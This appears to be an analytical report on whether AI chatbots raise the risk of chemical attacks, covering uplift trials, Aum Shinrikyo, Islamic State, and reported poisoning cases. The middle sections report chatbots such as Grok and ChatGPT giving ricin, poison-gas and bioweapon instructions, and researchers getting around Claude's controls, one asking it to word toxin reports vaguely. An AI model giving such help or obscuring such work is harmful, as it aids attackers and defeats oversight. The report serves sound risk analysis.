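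Newer models will probably do better than those in the trial, with more improvement on some steps than others. Many of the AI users' difficulties with assembling DNA came from wrong answers, which a better model might not give. Better answers would do less to help a novice with poor technique. How people use the models matters too. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and people who used AI more heavily were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for the most advanced models. For work that is mainly finding and combining information, their trial probably understates what a model of late 2026 could add, but nobody can calculate by how much from data collected in 2025.

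Physical trials will always lag behind the latest models to some extent. Participants in Hong's trial got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The last session was on 22 August, so they had little time with either. The results appeared six months later, in February 2026, the same month Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

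## Barriers and intent: what stands between instructions and an attack

The uplift trials measured how much AI improved people's plans or laboratory work. Forecasting more chemical attacks also requires assuming that a lack of information has been holding chemical terrorism back. This is true only if some people would carry out a chemical attack once they knew how, and if a chatbot can put what they lack into words.

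The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came close to this premise when it stated that AI was lowering "some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. It added that the effect on real weapons remained unclear, partly because of secrecy and bans on testing. Lowering some barriers makes little difference if the remaining ones still stop people.

Experts made a similar forecast a generation ago. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that, in the years after a Japanese cult's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No group is known to have injured as many people with chemicals since, although the internet has made a great deal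 of information about chemistry available to anyone. This counts against the simplest form of the premise that wider access to information leads to attacks, but it doesn't settle the matter, because police and intelligence services also paid more attention after 1995 and a chatbot, unlike a web page, can answer questions.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled about two dozen properties there, and had offices in three other countries. Its recruits included trained chemists and physicists. Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, while Stratfor, a commercial intelligence firm, puts the figure in the tens of millions.

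Much of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. These leaders knew things that nobody else did, but they were recalling events from many years earlier and had reasons to influence how they were seen. Bleek, who draws heavily on the study, worked on its early stages.

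Bleek says the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, shifted his aim from surviving an apocalypse to starting one after his party won almost no votes in Japan's 1990 election. By that autumn, the cult was building chemical weapons facilities. It used the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch by its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The cult also made small amounts of other agents and tried to assassinate people with some of them. Bleek says these attempts all failed, but Japanese courts convicted members of killing one man with the nerve agent VX.

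Aum showed that a private group can make a chemical weapon and kill people with it. It took the cult about four years to get from the election to the Matsumoto attack, and many of the delays had little to do with chemistry. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. They also spent time on plasma guns and on searching Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's chemical and nuclear projects, blame fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership, all of which hampered the cult despite its wealth.

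Fear of the police also slowed the work. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the chemical weapons facilities stood on that land. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team judged the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times. In March 1995, the same fear prompted an attack. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* reports that Asahara learned of a likely raid on 18 March and ordered his followers to prepare sarin. They attacked the subway on 20 March, and the raids began on 22 March.

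A chatbot would have told Aum's chemists little that they could not work out themselves, although it might have saved them some time. It could have helped the cult more in choosing projects. Aum spent years on biological weapons alongside its chemical programme, and a competent adviser could have told its leaders early on that the biological work was failing.

The cult's leaders probably would not have listened to an adviser who brought them bad news about their chemistry. The cult tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, which showed no ill effects. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but didn't become ill. The cult released the liquid near its targets anyway, and nobody appears to have been harmed. This episode comes from the biological programme, but it is relevant to chemistry too because it shows how the leaders treated bad news.

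A group that needs thousands of members and two dozen properties, as Aum did, is easy to notice, even for inattentive police. If AI could do the intellectual work of many specialists, a much smaller group might do the same in greater secrecy. But Aum's ordinary members mainly supplied labour. They staffed production sites, probably often without knowing what they were helping to make. A chatbot cannot take over that work, though automated laboratories might one day do some of it, if a group could get access to one.

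### Islamic State

Unlike Aum, Islamic State held territory where no police force could raid it. From June 2014 until July 2017 it held at least part of Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, which has a major university. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the group responsible for using sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, at Marea in Syria in August 2015 and at Um Hawsh in September 2016. Researchers have recorded dozens of other alleged chemical attacks by the group in Syria and Iraq, many of them still unconfirmed.

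Islamic State's chemical attacks injured and frightened people but killed few compared with its other weapons. One truck bomb in the Karrada district of Baghdad killed about 300 people in July 2016, far more than investigators have documented for all of the group's chemical attacks combined. This record fits Blum's judgement that the group made a poor-quality agent and had little success in using it.

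Columb Strack, an analyst writing in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2017, concluded that the Islamic State seemed to have abandoned chemical weapons production when it lost Mosul. Surviving members still knew their chemistry, so knowledge was evidently not enough without somewhere to work. But the group was also losing specialists and fighters, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of losing territory.

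Better advice could have mattered more to Islamic State than to Aum. Islamic State already had premises, materials, willing staff and a war in which to use the product, but its weakness was the quality of what it made. An AI system that could find faults in a chemical process might have helped improve that quality. An organisation that has overcome every other barrier is therefore more worrying than a novice who faces all of them.

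The group also tried to advise people abroad. In 2017 Australian police arrested two brothers in Sydney. An Islamic State operative overseas had been guiding them by message, first in a plot to bomb an aircraft and later in an attempt to make a device that would release a poisonous gas. Courts convicted both men, though police said they had been a long way from a working chemical device. The Islamic State supporter who made ricin in Germany in 2018 got his instructions in a similar way.

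These plots are a rough test of the premise, because a distant instructor, like a chatbot, can supply only words and perhaps pictures. In both, instructions led to an attempt, which supports the fear that advice can prompt people to act. None of the three men, two in Sydney and one in Germany, completed an attack, though the police may have stopped them before they could learn from their mistakes.

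### Can written advice replace skill?

The dispute over tacit knowledge is mostly about biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) argues that since the 1980s people have mistakenly expected one new technology after another to let untrained people make biological weapons: first synthetic biology, then DNA synthesis, then the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now AI. In her view, the main obstacles were always building up practical skill, adapting procedures to local conditions and joining the separate stages into a working whole, not a lack of technology.

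Her strongest example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. One institute designed it and sent samples and complete, detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there were professionals with state funding, but they could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original design.

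Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits makes an experiment work. Some belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A chatbot's instructions convey none of these directly. She adds that a user without training can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

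By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that safety assessments create false confidence when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed 77 people in 2011. Working largely alone, he had carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that if written guidance was enough for him, then much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, and a language model can supply them.

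Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 about a virology task and report that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, so this is evidence only about the quality of the text. Hong and colleagues had novices work in a biology laboratory, some with AI models and some without, and those with AI were not detectably more likely to finish the core tasks.

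Breivik's case is closer to chemical weapons than the Soviet factory is, because he did chemistry and worked without a state behind him. But he made an explosive, so his case doesn't show whether he could have made, handled and used a poison. His case is also well known because he succeeded. To learn how often written guidance is enough, researchers would need to count the people who followed similar instructions and gave up, injured themselves or were arrested, and those people are less well documented.

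The Soviet example is an imperfect guide to terrorism because Stepnogorsk had to make a weapon reliably, on an industrial scale and to military standards. An attacker who wants to hurt a few people once can accept a crude product and a high chance of failure. A large team's knowledge matters most for tasks that need a large team, and some chemical attacks do not. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a barrier to a mass-casualty attack but not to a poisoning.

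Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises analysts who reduce it to laboratory tips that someone could write down. No chatbot, however good, can supply tacit knowledge if the term means knowledge that words cannot convey. But if it means knowledge that nobody has yet written down, a model that can discuss a failed experiment, or analyse a photograph of one, may supply some of it. Her point about undetected errors will also be weaker if models make fewer of them, though even accurate instructions need someone skilled to carry them out.

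Chemistry seems to demand less tacit knowledge than biology. At the launch of his study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." Bleek draws a similar contrast from Aum's record, in which the chemists succeeded and the biologists failed. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) rate skill as a bigger obstacle than materials to biological weapons because living organisms evolve and react unpredictably to handling. That reason does not carry over to chemicals, which do not evolve. But Danzig was describing people with appropriate training, which Aum's chemists had, so his remark is not evidence that an untrained person could follow the same recipe.

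Better information can raise the risk of an attack even where skill or materials are the main obstacle. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the multiple-choice test that Reflection AI used for chemistry, gives three reasons for this in defending tests of biological weapons knowledge. Automation and outsourcing may weaken the other obstacles, some knowledge helps people overcome them, and knowledge of more dangerous agents can make a successful attack worse. All three reasons could also apply to chemistry.

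If AI advice raises the chance of success at one stage of an attack from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing the whole attack rises by 20 per cent. If it does this at two stages, the chance rises by 44 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no detailed model, even for biology, of how access to information changes the risk across the whole chain from plan to harm.

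### What specialists expect

In a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dated September 2025, Bajema and Zarka tried to judge all the stages together. Early interviews shaped a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise, with the option to explain their reasoning. At a workshop, people from government, universities and industry then discussed the results and developed scenarios for the next five to ten years.

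Bajema and Zarka describe the outlook for chemical weapons as "Incremental Gains, Not a Revolution". They think AI may lower the barrier slightly for newcomers but do not expect it to change the calculation for most of them. They call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser" across all three kinds of weapon, meaning that it speeds up people who already have skills and resources more than it helps others catch up.

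For chemical weapons, they expect people with some background in chemistry to gain the most from AI. This is plausible because such people can spot errors in an answer and have the practical skill to use it. Many of the specialists they interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. If the specialists are right, people who warn about complete novices are focusing on the wrong group.

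Research has barely tested how much AI helps working chemists or recent chemistry graduates. Hong's trial studied novices in biology, and nobody in Gupta's chemical trial had a chemistry degree. Even a small proportional gain for trained chemists could matter more than a large one for novices, because the chemists start with a much better chance of success.

The study records expert judgement rather than observations of attackers using AI. Bajema and Zarka considered much of the existing literature speculative, so they favoured specialists who advise or support governments. These specialists know how real programmes have worked, but they may share assumptions drawn from past programmes and from one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Bajema and Zarka also warned that fast progress in AI could soon make their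 conclusions out of date.

### Who would want to, and why with chemicals?

A person who can make a chemical weapon is a threat only if they also want one. Bajema and Zarka complain that writing on AI and biological weapons concentrates on capability and neglects intent. They point out that information on how to cause biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have gone beyond an interest in such weapons. Their specialists similarly criticized risk analysts for tending to imagine attackers as unusually inventive, when most stick with methods they know.

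Lentzos and colleagues instead take the rarity of attacks as a sign of difficulty, reasoning that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results. Attacks could be rare because they are difficult, because few people want to carry them out, or both, and we can't tell which from the historical record alone. The distinction matters for AI in chemistry as much as in biology. A tool that reduces the difficulty could lead to more attacks if difficulty has kept the number down, but it will change little if few people want to attack in this way.

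Attackers also have alternatives to chemical weapons. Stratfor concluded from Aum's record that guns and explosives are far cheaper and more effective for causing mass casualties. Breivik's homemade bomb killed eight people, and his attack with firearms later the same day killed 69. An AI system that gives advice on chemical weapons may also give advice on bombs, so a general improvement in AI could make chemicals less attractive to some attackers. Others want poison because it can be used secretly or because of the fear it causes. Bajema and Zarka's specialists see interest in chemical weapons shifting towards sabotage, targeted killing and small-scale terror.

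Intent and capability are separate, but one can affect the other. Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit mass violence, that 2 per cent of them try to use chemicals, and that 1 per cent of those who try succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If AI doubles the chance of success, that number rises to 0.4. If the prospect of AI help also persuades twice as many people to choose chemicals, it rises to 0.8. An uplift trial can detect only the first effect, because the organisers choose the task and the participants do not want to attack anyone.

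Public discussion of a weapon can also influence whether a group chooses it. After his biological attacks kept failing, Asahara came to suspect that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. Bleek thinks American officials had no such plan. Still, Asahara had followed their warnings and adjusted his view of which weapons were worth pursuing.

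Aum wanted to carry out attacks before it had the means, and kept trying through years of failure. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be an early sign of a more successful one, and that authorities should respond firmly to it. Japanese authorities had such a sign in 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building during one of the cult's attempts to spread anthrax. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

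## Observed use: what the record shows and what silence proves

Evidence about AI can go unexamined, as the samples from Aum's building did. It is held in company chat logs, on seized phones and in court files, and only some of it becomes public. In at least four public cases, police or a plaintiff linked a chatbot to poison. The published evidence has not shown in any of them that the chatbot made an attack possible or more harmful.

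### Four kinds of record

A news story that someone "used AI to plan a poisoning" may be based on very different evidence.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Someone asked an AI system about something dangerous | Why they asked |
| Misuse attempt | Someone tried to get harmful help from an AI system | Whether the help was any good and whether they acted on it |
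| Plot in which AI was used | Someone preparing an attack consulted an AI system | Whether the answers mattered |
| Attack in which AI changed the outcome | Without AI, the attack would have failed, done less harm or never happened | How often this happens |

An investigator needs evidence of purpose to show that a query was a misuse attempt. Most people who ask a chatbot how much of a medicine is dangerous are probably patients, worried parents, students or crime writers. Showing that there was a plot requires evidence from outside the chat, such as a purchase or a weapon.

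Showing that AI changed the outcome is much harder, because it requires a comparison with what the same person would have done without AI. An uplift trial uses a control group to make this comparison, which a criminal case doesn't have. Investigators can still look for clues, such as whether the person had tried before, whether a search engine or a medicine leaflet would have given the same answer, and whether the AI corrected a mistake that would have ruined the plan.

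Tests produce records that look like misuse attempts. In January 2026, the British broadcaster LBC found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could be made to give instructions for ricin and two poison gases, according to the American business magazine Inc. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use to 27 AI models. It found that 32 per cent produced "genuinely usable" results, according to *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools* (Prior, 2026), which does not say how many of the requests concerned chemicals. Both exercises are evidence that models will answer such requests, but the people asking were journalists and researchers.

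### Poisonings in which chatbots appear

The deadliest of the four cases is in South Korea, where police arrested a 21-year-old woman in February 2026 on suspicion of killing two men in Seoul motels by putting sedatives in their drinks. The News International's *Woman allegedly used ChatGPT to plan murders of two men* (2026) says investigators found questions to ChatGPT on her phone about mixing sleeping pills with alcohol and how dangerous that could be. She reportedly admitted mixing the drinks but said she had not realised that the amounts could kill. The authorities raised the charges to murder partly because they regard those questions as evidence of intent.

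A chat log can be good evidence of what a suspect knew but poor evidence that the chatbot made a difference. Medicine leaflets also warn about combining sedatives and alcohol. VICE's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Plot Murders of Two Men* adds that, according to police, the woman had drugged a former partner in December 2025. He lost consciousness but survived, and police say she then increased the dose. She could have learned to do that from the failed attempt alone. ChatGPT might also have convinced her that a larger dose would kill, but neither report quotes its answers.

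In a case in Charlotte, North Carolina, the chat records are fuller, but nobody has proved that a poisoning took place. Police arrested a woman in 2025 and accused her of putting prescription drugs in her husband's energy drink. According to a police affidavit cited in The Independent's *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband*, she used ChatGPT to research dangerous drug combinations, ricin and two poisonous plants. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026. They lacked physical evidence but said there was evidence of "extensive research and planning" (Quinn, 2026, *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him*).

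The husband is now suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hindustan Times reports that his complaint includes what he says are screenshots of the chatbot discussing fatal amounts of a plant poison and how a poisoner might conceal it. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. If the screenshots are genuine, ChatGPT supplied information it should probably have withheld. But the screenshots concern a plant poison, while the criminal case was about prescription drugs, so they don't show that the husband swallowed anything the chatbot had described.

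The screenshots do not show why she asked, either. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT that she feared her husband would poison her. He claims she was planning a murder in these conversations, but he also accuses the chatbot of feeding her unfounded fears. If she was truly afraid, some of her questions may have been attempts to protect herself.

The incident in Mumbai in June 2026 came closest to a mass attack. Police arrested a man who was handing out capsules of rat poison at a religious procession and claiming they were painkillers or immunity boosters. At least 11 people fell ill, and he was carrying thousands more capsules. NDTV Profit's *Major Security Scare Averted In Mumbai* (2026) quotes unnamed police sources as saying he had used Google and AI to research how different doses affect the body. *Mumbai Muharram Poisonous Capsules Case* (Dodmani, 2026) also reports the police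 allegation about AI, and says officers were still examining the man's phone. According to Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, police filed a 700-page charge sheet that autumn, attributing the plot to a personal grudge.

There is little sign that AI made the Mumbai attack worse. According to the police sources, the man got the idea from a rat infestation near his home and could easily obtain the poison. He had also used an ordinary search engine, so he may have learned nothing extra from the AI. The 11 people who fell ill were soon out of danger, and the attack ended because women volunteering at the procession became suspicious and told the police. Chat records from the phone, if prosecutors produce them in court, would be much better evidence than remarks by unnamed officers.

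In the fourth case, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor in November 2025 who, they say, was planning to use ricin in an attack for Islamic State. The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe* has a section headed "Making ricin using AI", but its evidence about AI is a remark by officials that his "AI searches", together with items from his home, indicated an attempt to make the toxin. Inc. says the officials had evidence from his ChatGPT history.

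Investigators believe the doctor had neither isolated ricin nor found an effective way to deliver it, although a forensic laboratory allegedly detected traces. His lawyer says someone lured him into what he thought was a castor oil business, and that he was never told to extract ricin. If the prosecution is right, the doctor used AI in the plot, but it did not get him to a working weapon. He also had medical training and, allegedly, a handler abroad, so investigators would need to separate the chatbot's help from other help. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* (2026) quotes at length from a statement by India's National Investigation Agency, which took over the case. In the quoted passages, the agency accuses the doctor of turning his home into a laboratory and does not mention AI.

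In Seoul, Charlotte and Mumbai, the suspects allegedly used products that were already on sale or prescribed, and asked AI about their effects. They did not need to make a poison, so these cases are not evidence of whether a chatbot can guide someone through production. They do suggest that AI is most likely to appear first in criminal cases involving ready-made products, because a person who has a toxic product at home can act on a simple answer about doses without any of the skills that were lacking in the failed ricin plot.

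### The bombings are a separate count

AI's role is better documented in two American bombings of 2025. According to NBC Los Angeles, federal authorities said records from an AI chat program showed the main suspect in the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing researching explosives. Officials also said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. Both men carried out their attacks, but again the authorities did not establish that they would have failed without the AI's answers.

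These cases show that investigators look for chat records and publicise what they find, although the cases don't belong in a count of chemical attacks. The authorities announced the Las Vegas findings in the same month as the explosion and the Palm Springs findings the month after. If a chemical attack drew as much police attention, investigators would probably find and publicise any chat records as quickly, provided that the attacker had left a readable phone or account.

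Interviews with members of armed groups also provide evidence of AI use. Prior describes Cambridge University research in which members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, said the group had used several chatbots to plan attacks and design explosive devices. He also quotes Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, who expects more attacks to involve AI in some way but doubts that AI will make them more successful. If Dass is right, the number of plots involving AI could rise steeply without any increase in harm.

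### What the companies have disclosed

AI companies can see requests from all their users, whereas police see only the people they investigate. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says that the chatbot gave "detailed, workable answers". The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026) reports more cautiously that some users got step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

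Most examples in the summaries involve pathogens. The closest to chemical weapons is a request about ricin. According to Mediafax (2026), a Romanian news agency, ChatGPT gave the user detailed instructions, and the user mentioned killing their parents. That remark makes the exchange look like attempted misuse, although it could have been a tasteless joke. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to. So OpenAI did not prompt a police inquiry that could have found out whether the user was serious.

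Mediafax also reports that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok for similar instructions. People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the requests were real efforts to make weapons or attempts to test the chatbots, so the figure of "hundreds" does not show how many users were dangerous. If 500 people asked, for example, there would be five dangerous users if 1 per cent were serious and 100 if 20 per cent were.

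When the employees mentioned high-school students, they were judging how easy the text was to follow. Nobody is known to have tested whether a student could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. The Wall Street Journal's findings are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but only weak evidence that anyone came closer to a weapon.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven areas, none of which is chemical weapons: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models' abilities.

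Two of the five biological cases involved toxins, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers. In one, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue venom components and build software that proposed new variants. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the software could also design paralysing agents. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of the material vaguely in progress reports.

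Anthropic's filters did little to stop this work, because the company had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The request for vagueness is suspicious, but a researcher might also make one to protect unpublished results or obey secrecy rules. The published evidence shows research with possible harmful uses, but no clear attempts at misuse.

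The conventional weapons part of the report includes a case with stronger evidence. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, returned to Claude to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic could connect these chats to a physical weapon and a date, which it does not do for any toxin. It still found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

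Anthropic may have found chemical misuse even though it published no chemical section. The company says it chose its "most notable and novel" cases, so it may have left out chemical requests that it considered less important or preferred not to publish. It also sees only part of the activity of people who use several companies' models. Anthropic understandably withheld the researchers' names, countries and materials, so outsiders cannot check its account of them.

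Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. A count like this is more useful than a few striking cases because it includes the harmless work. A similar count for chemistry would give outsiders some idea of how often worrying requests occur.

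### How possibilities enter the record as events

The Western Journal, an American conservative news site, reported Anthropic's findings under the headline *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI for Chemical Weapons Research* (2026). The article describes bioweapons and gives a mosquito-borne virus as its example. The two toxin cases might have given the headline some basis, but the article does not mention them. Someone searching the news for AI and chemical weapons would find this headline and could easily count it as a chemical weapons case.

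CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* gets the type of weapon right and makes clear that Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. But it reports Anthropic as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability" without showing that anyone would use that capability to develop weapons. Anthropic wrote this about laboratory-style tests of its models. It said the cases went further and were evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to get help with work that could be misused, though not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

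Databases can record possibilities in entries that look like events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse*, records that Anthropic and OpenAI were recruiting specialists in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The entry states that "no direct harm has occurred yet" but classes the recruitment as an "AI Hazard" because AI could plausibly contribute to catastrophic harm.

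The classification follows the monitor's own definition, and tracking hazards is reasonable. But the event it logged was an effort to prevent misuse. If companies hired more safety staff, the number of chemical hazards in the database could rise even as the danger fell.

Other OECD entries record tests and press investigations. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) concerns experts whom AI companies hired to test their chatbots. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) covers the July revelations about ChatGPT. An AI system wrote the summaries and the explanations for the labels, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the information as its official view. A researcher can use the monitor to find news reports, but needs to read each one before counting it.

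### The same test for benefits

Claims about what AI can do against chemical weapons also need evidence of use. In September 2025 the OPCW's staff described their plans in *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). The organisation had selected four research projects on identifying chemicals and forensics. It was examining whether AI could help review draft national laws, and it hoped to add AI-assisted virtual reality to training for emergency workers. The document names no AI tool in routine use at the OPCW.

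The staff wrote that the four projects, once completed, "will demonstrate the technical feasibility" of using AI in the OPCW's work. They assumed a result that the projects had not yet produced and might not produce. People make the same mistake when they assume that a chatbot can guide a beginner to a weapon.

Members of the OPCW's working group on AI proposed further uses of AI when they met that month, including interpreting chemical measurements, spotting anomalies in monitoring data and anticipating new ways of making banned substances (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). These proposals are claims about what AI could do, and some may prove very useful.

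The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, was further ahead. One of its staff told the working group that the agency used AI tools every day to transcribe, translate and sort public information. It had also built a secure chatbot for its staff and was developing prototypes to analyse satellite images and surveillance data. The daily uses are modest office tasks, so they show that an inspection body can use AI, but not that AI has detected a violation by any country.

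The working group also heard about AI in ordinary drug manufacturing. On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had delivered about 12,000 doses of seven medicines in a six-month pilot project. Its staff use digital tools, some with AI, and one system can guide people without expertise through chemical synthesis step by step. The meeting summary does not separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary automation. Members noted that designing the process in the first place still takes expertise, which also limits what the example shows about misuse.

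The OPCW documents are about a year old, and the organisation may have adopted some tools since. Its staff may also have been using AI for translation or drafting without mentioning it. The lack of any mention is therefore weak evidence that the OPCW wasn't using AI, just as a company's silence about misuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

### What four quiet years are worth

How much reassurance should people take from the lack of a confirmed chemical attack in which AI changed the outcome? A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose, for illustration, that such attacks happen at random with a constant average rate of *r* a year, and that investigators recognise a share *d* of them. The chance of recording none in *t* years is

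P(no recorded attacks) = e^(−*d* × *r* × *t*)

About four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If investigators recognise every such attack, a rate of 0.75 a year would leave only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. That rate is the 95 per cent upper bound, which statisticians often estimate by dividing three by the number of years (3/4 = 0.75). Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the absence of recorded attacks, but 0.75 a year would still mean three attacks every four years on average, so the bound is not very comforting.

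The same formula can compare two beliefs. Someone who expects one attack every 20 years (0.05 a year) would give four years with no recorded attack an 82 per cent chance, while someone who expects one every two years (0.5 a year) would give them 14 per cent. The lack of recorded attacks therefore favours the lower rate by about 6 to 1, or by only about 2.5 to 1 if half of all attacks go undetected.

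| Share of cases recognised | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Support for 0.05 a year over 0.5 | Probability of the lower rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Half | 1.5 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| One in ten | 7.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

Which row applies depends on the type of attack. A chemical attack that killed dozens of people would almost certainly be noticed, and investigators would search the attacker's devices. A single poisoning, however, can pass for illness, and even if police identify the poison and find the chat log, they may be unable to show that the AI's answers changed the outcome. The last row may therefore be the most realistic for small attacks, in which case we can learn almost nothing from silence.

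Companies' decisions also affect what comes to light. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The earlier lack of disclosures was therefore poor evidence that no such misuse was happening. The same problem arose outside chemistry and biology, before a mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI's automated system flagged the future shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided not to, according to Christian (2026) in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*.

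The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026. If only models released in the last year could have made a difference, the relevant period of silence is one year instead of four. Even with perfect detection, the upper bound then rises to 3 attacks a year, and the support for the lower rate falls to about 1.6 to 1.

Four years without a recorded AI-enabled attack are evidence against predictions of frequent attacks, but they are almost no help in judging whether to expect one every 20 years or one every 200.

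Under a looser definition, which counts any poisoning in which police say the suspect consulted AI, the record contains two cases in four years, in Seoul and Mumbai, assuming the police are right. That is an average of 0.5 a year, but with so few cases the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8. The rate will probably rise even if chatbots never make a poisoning more likely or more deadly, because people increasingly put such questions to chatbots instead of search engines.

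## False alarms: what acting on unevidenced chemical claims has cost

A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety, but governments have also made the opposite mistake of treating weak evidence of a chemical threat as proof. American and British officials did so at least three times between 1998 and 2003, over a factory in Sudan, Iraq's supposed stockpile and a flat in London. AI played no part in these cases, but in each one officials judged that an enemy might be doing something and then told the public that he was doing it. People can likewise turn a claim about what AI could do into a claim about what it is doing.

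### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004), unusually good intelligence soon established that Osama bin Laden and his associates were responsible. President Clinton's officials had much weaker evidence about one of the targets they chose in response, the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan.

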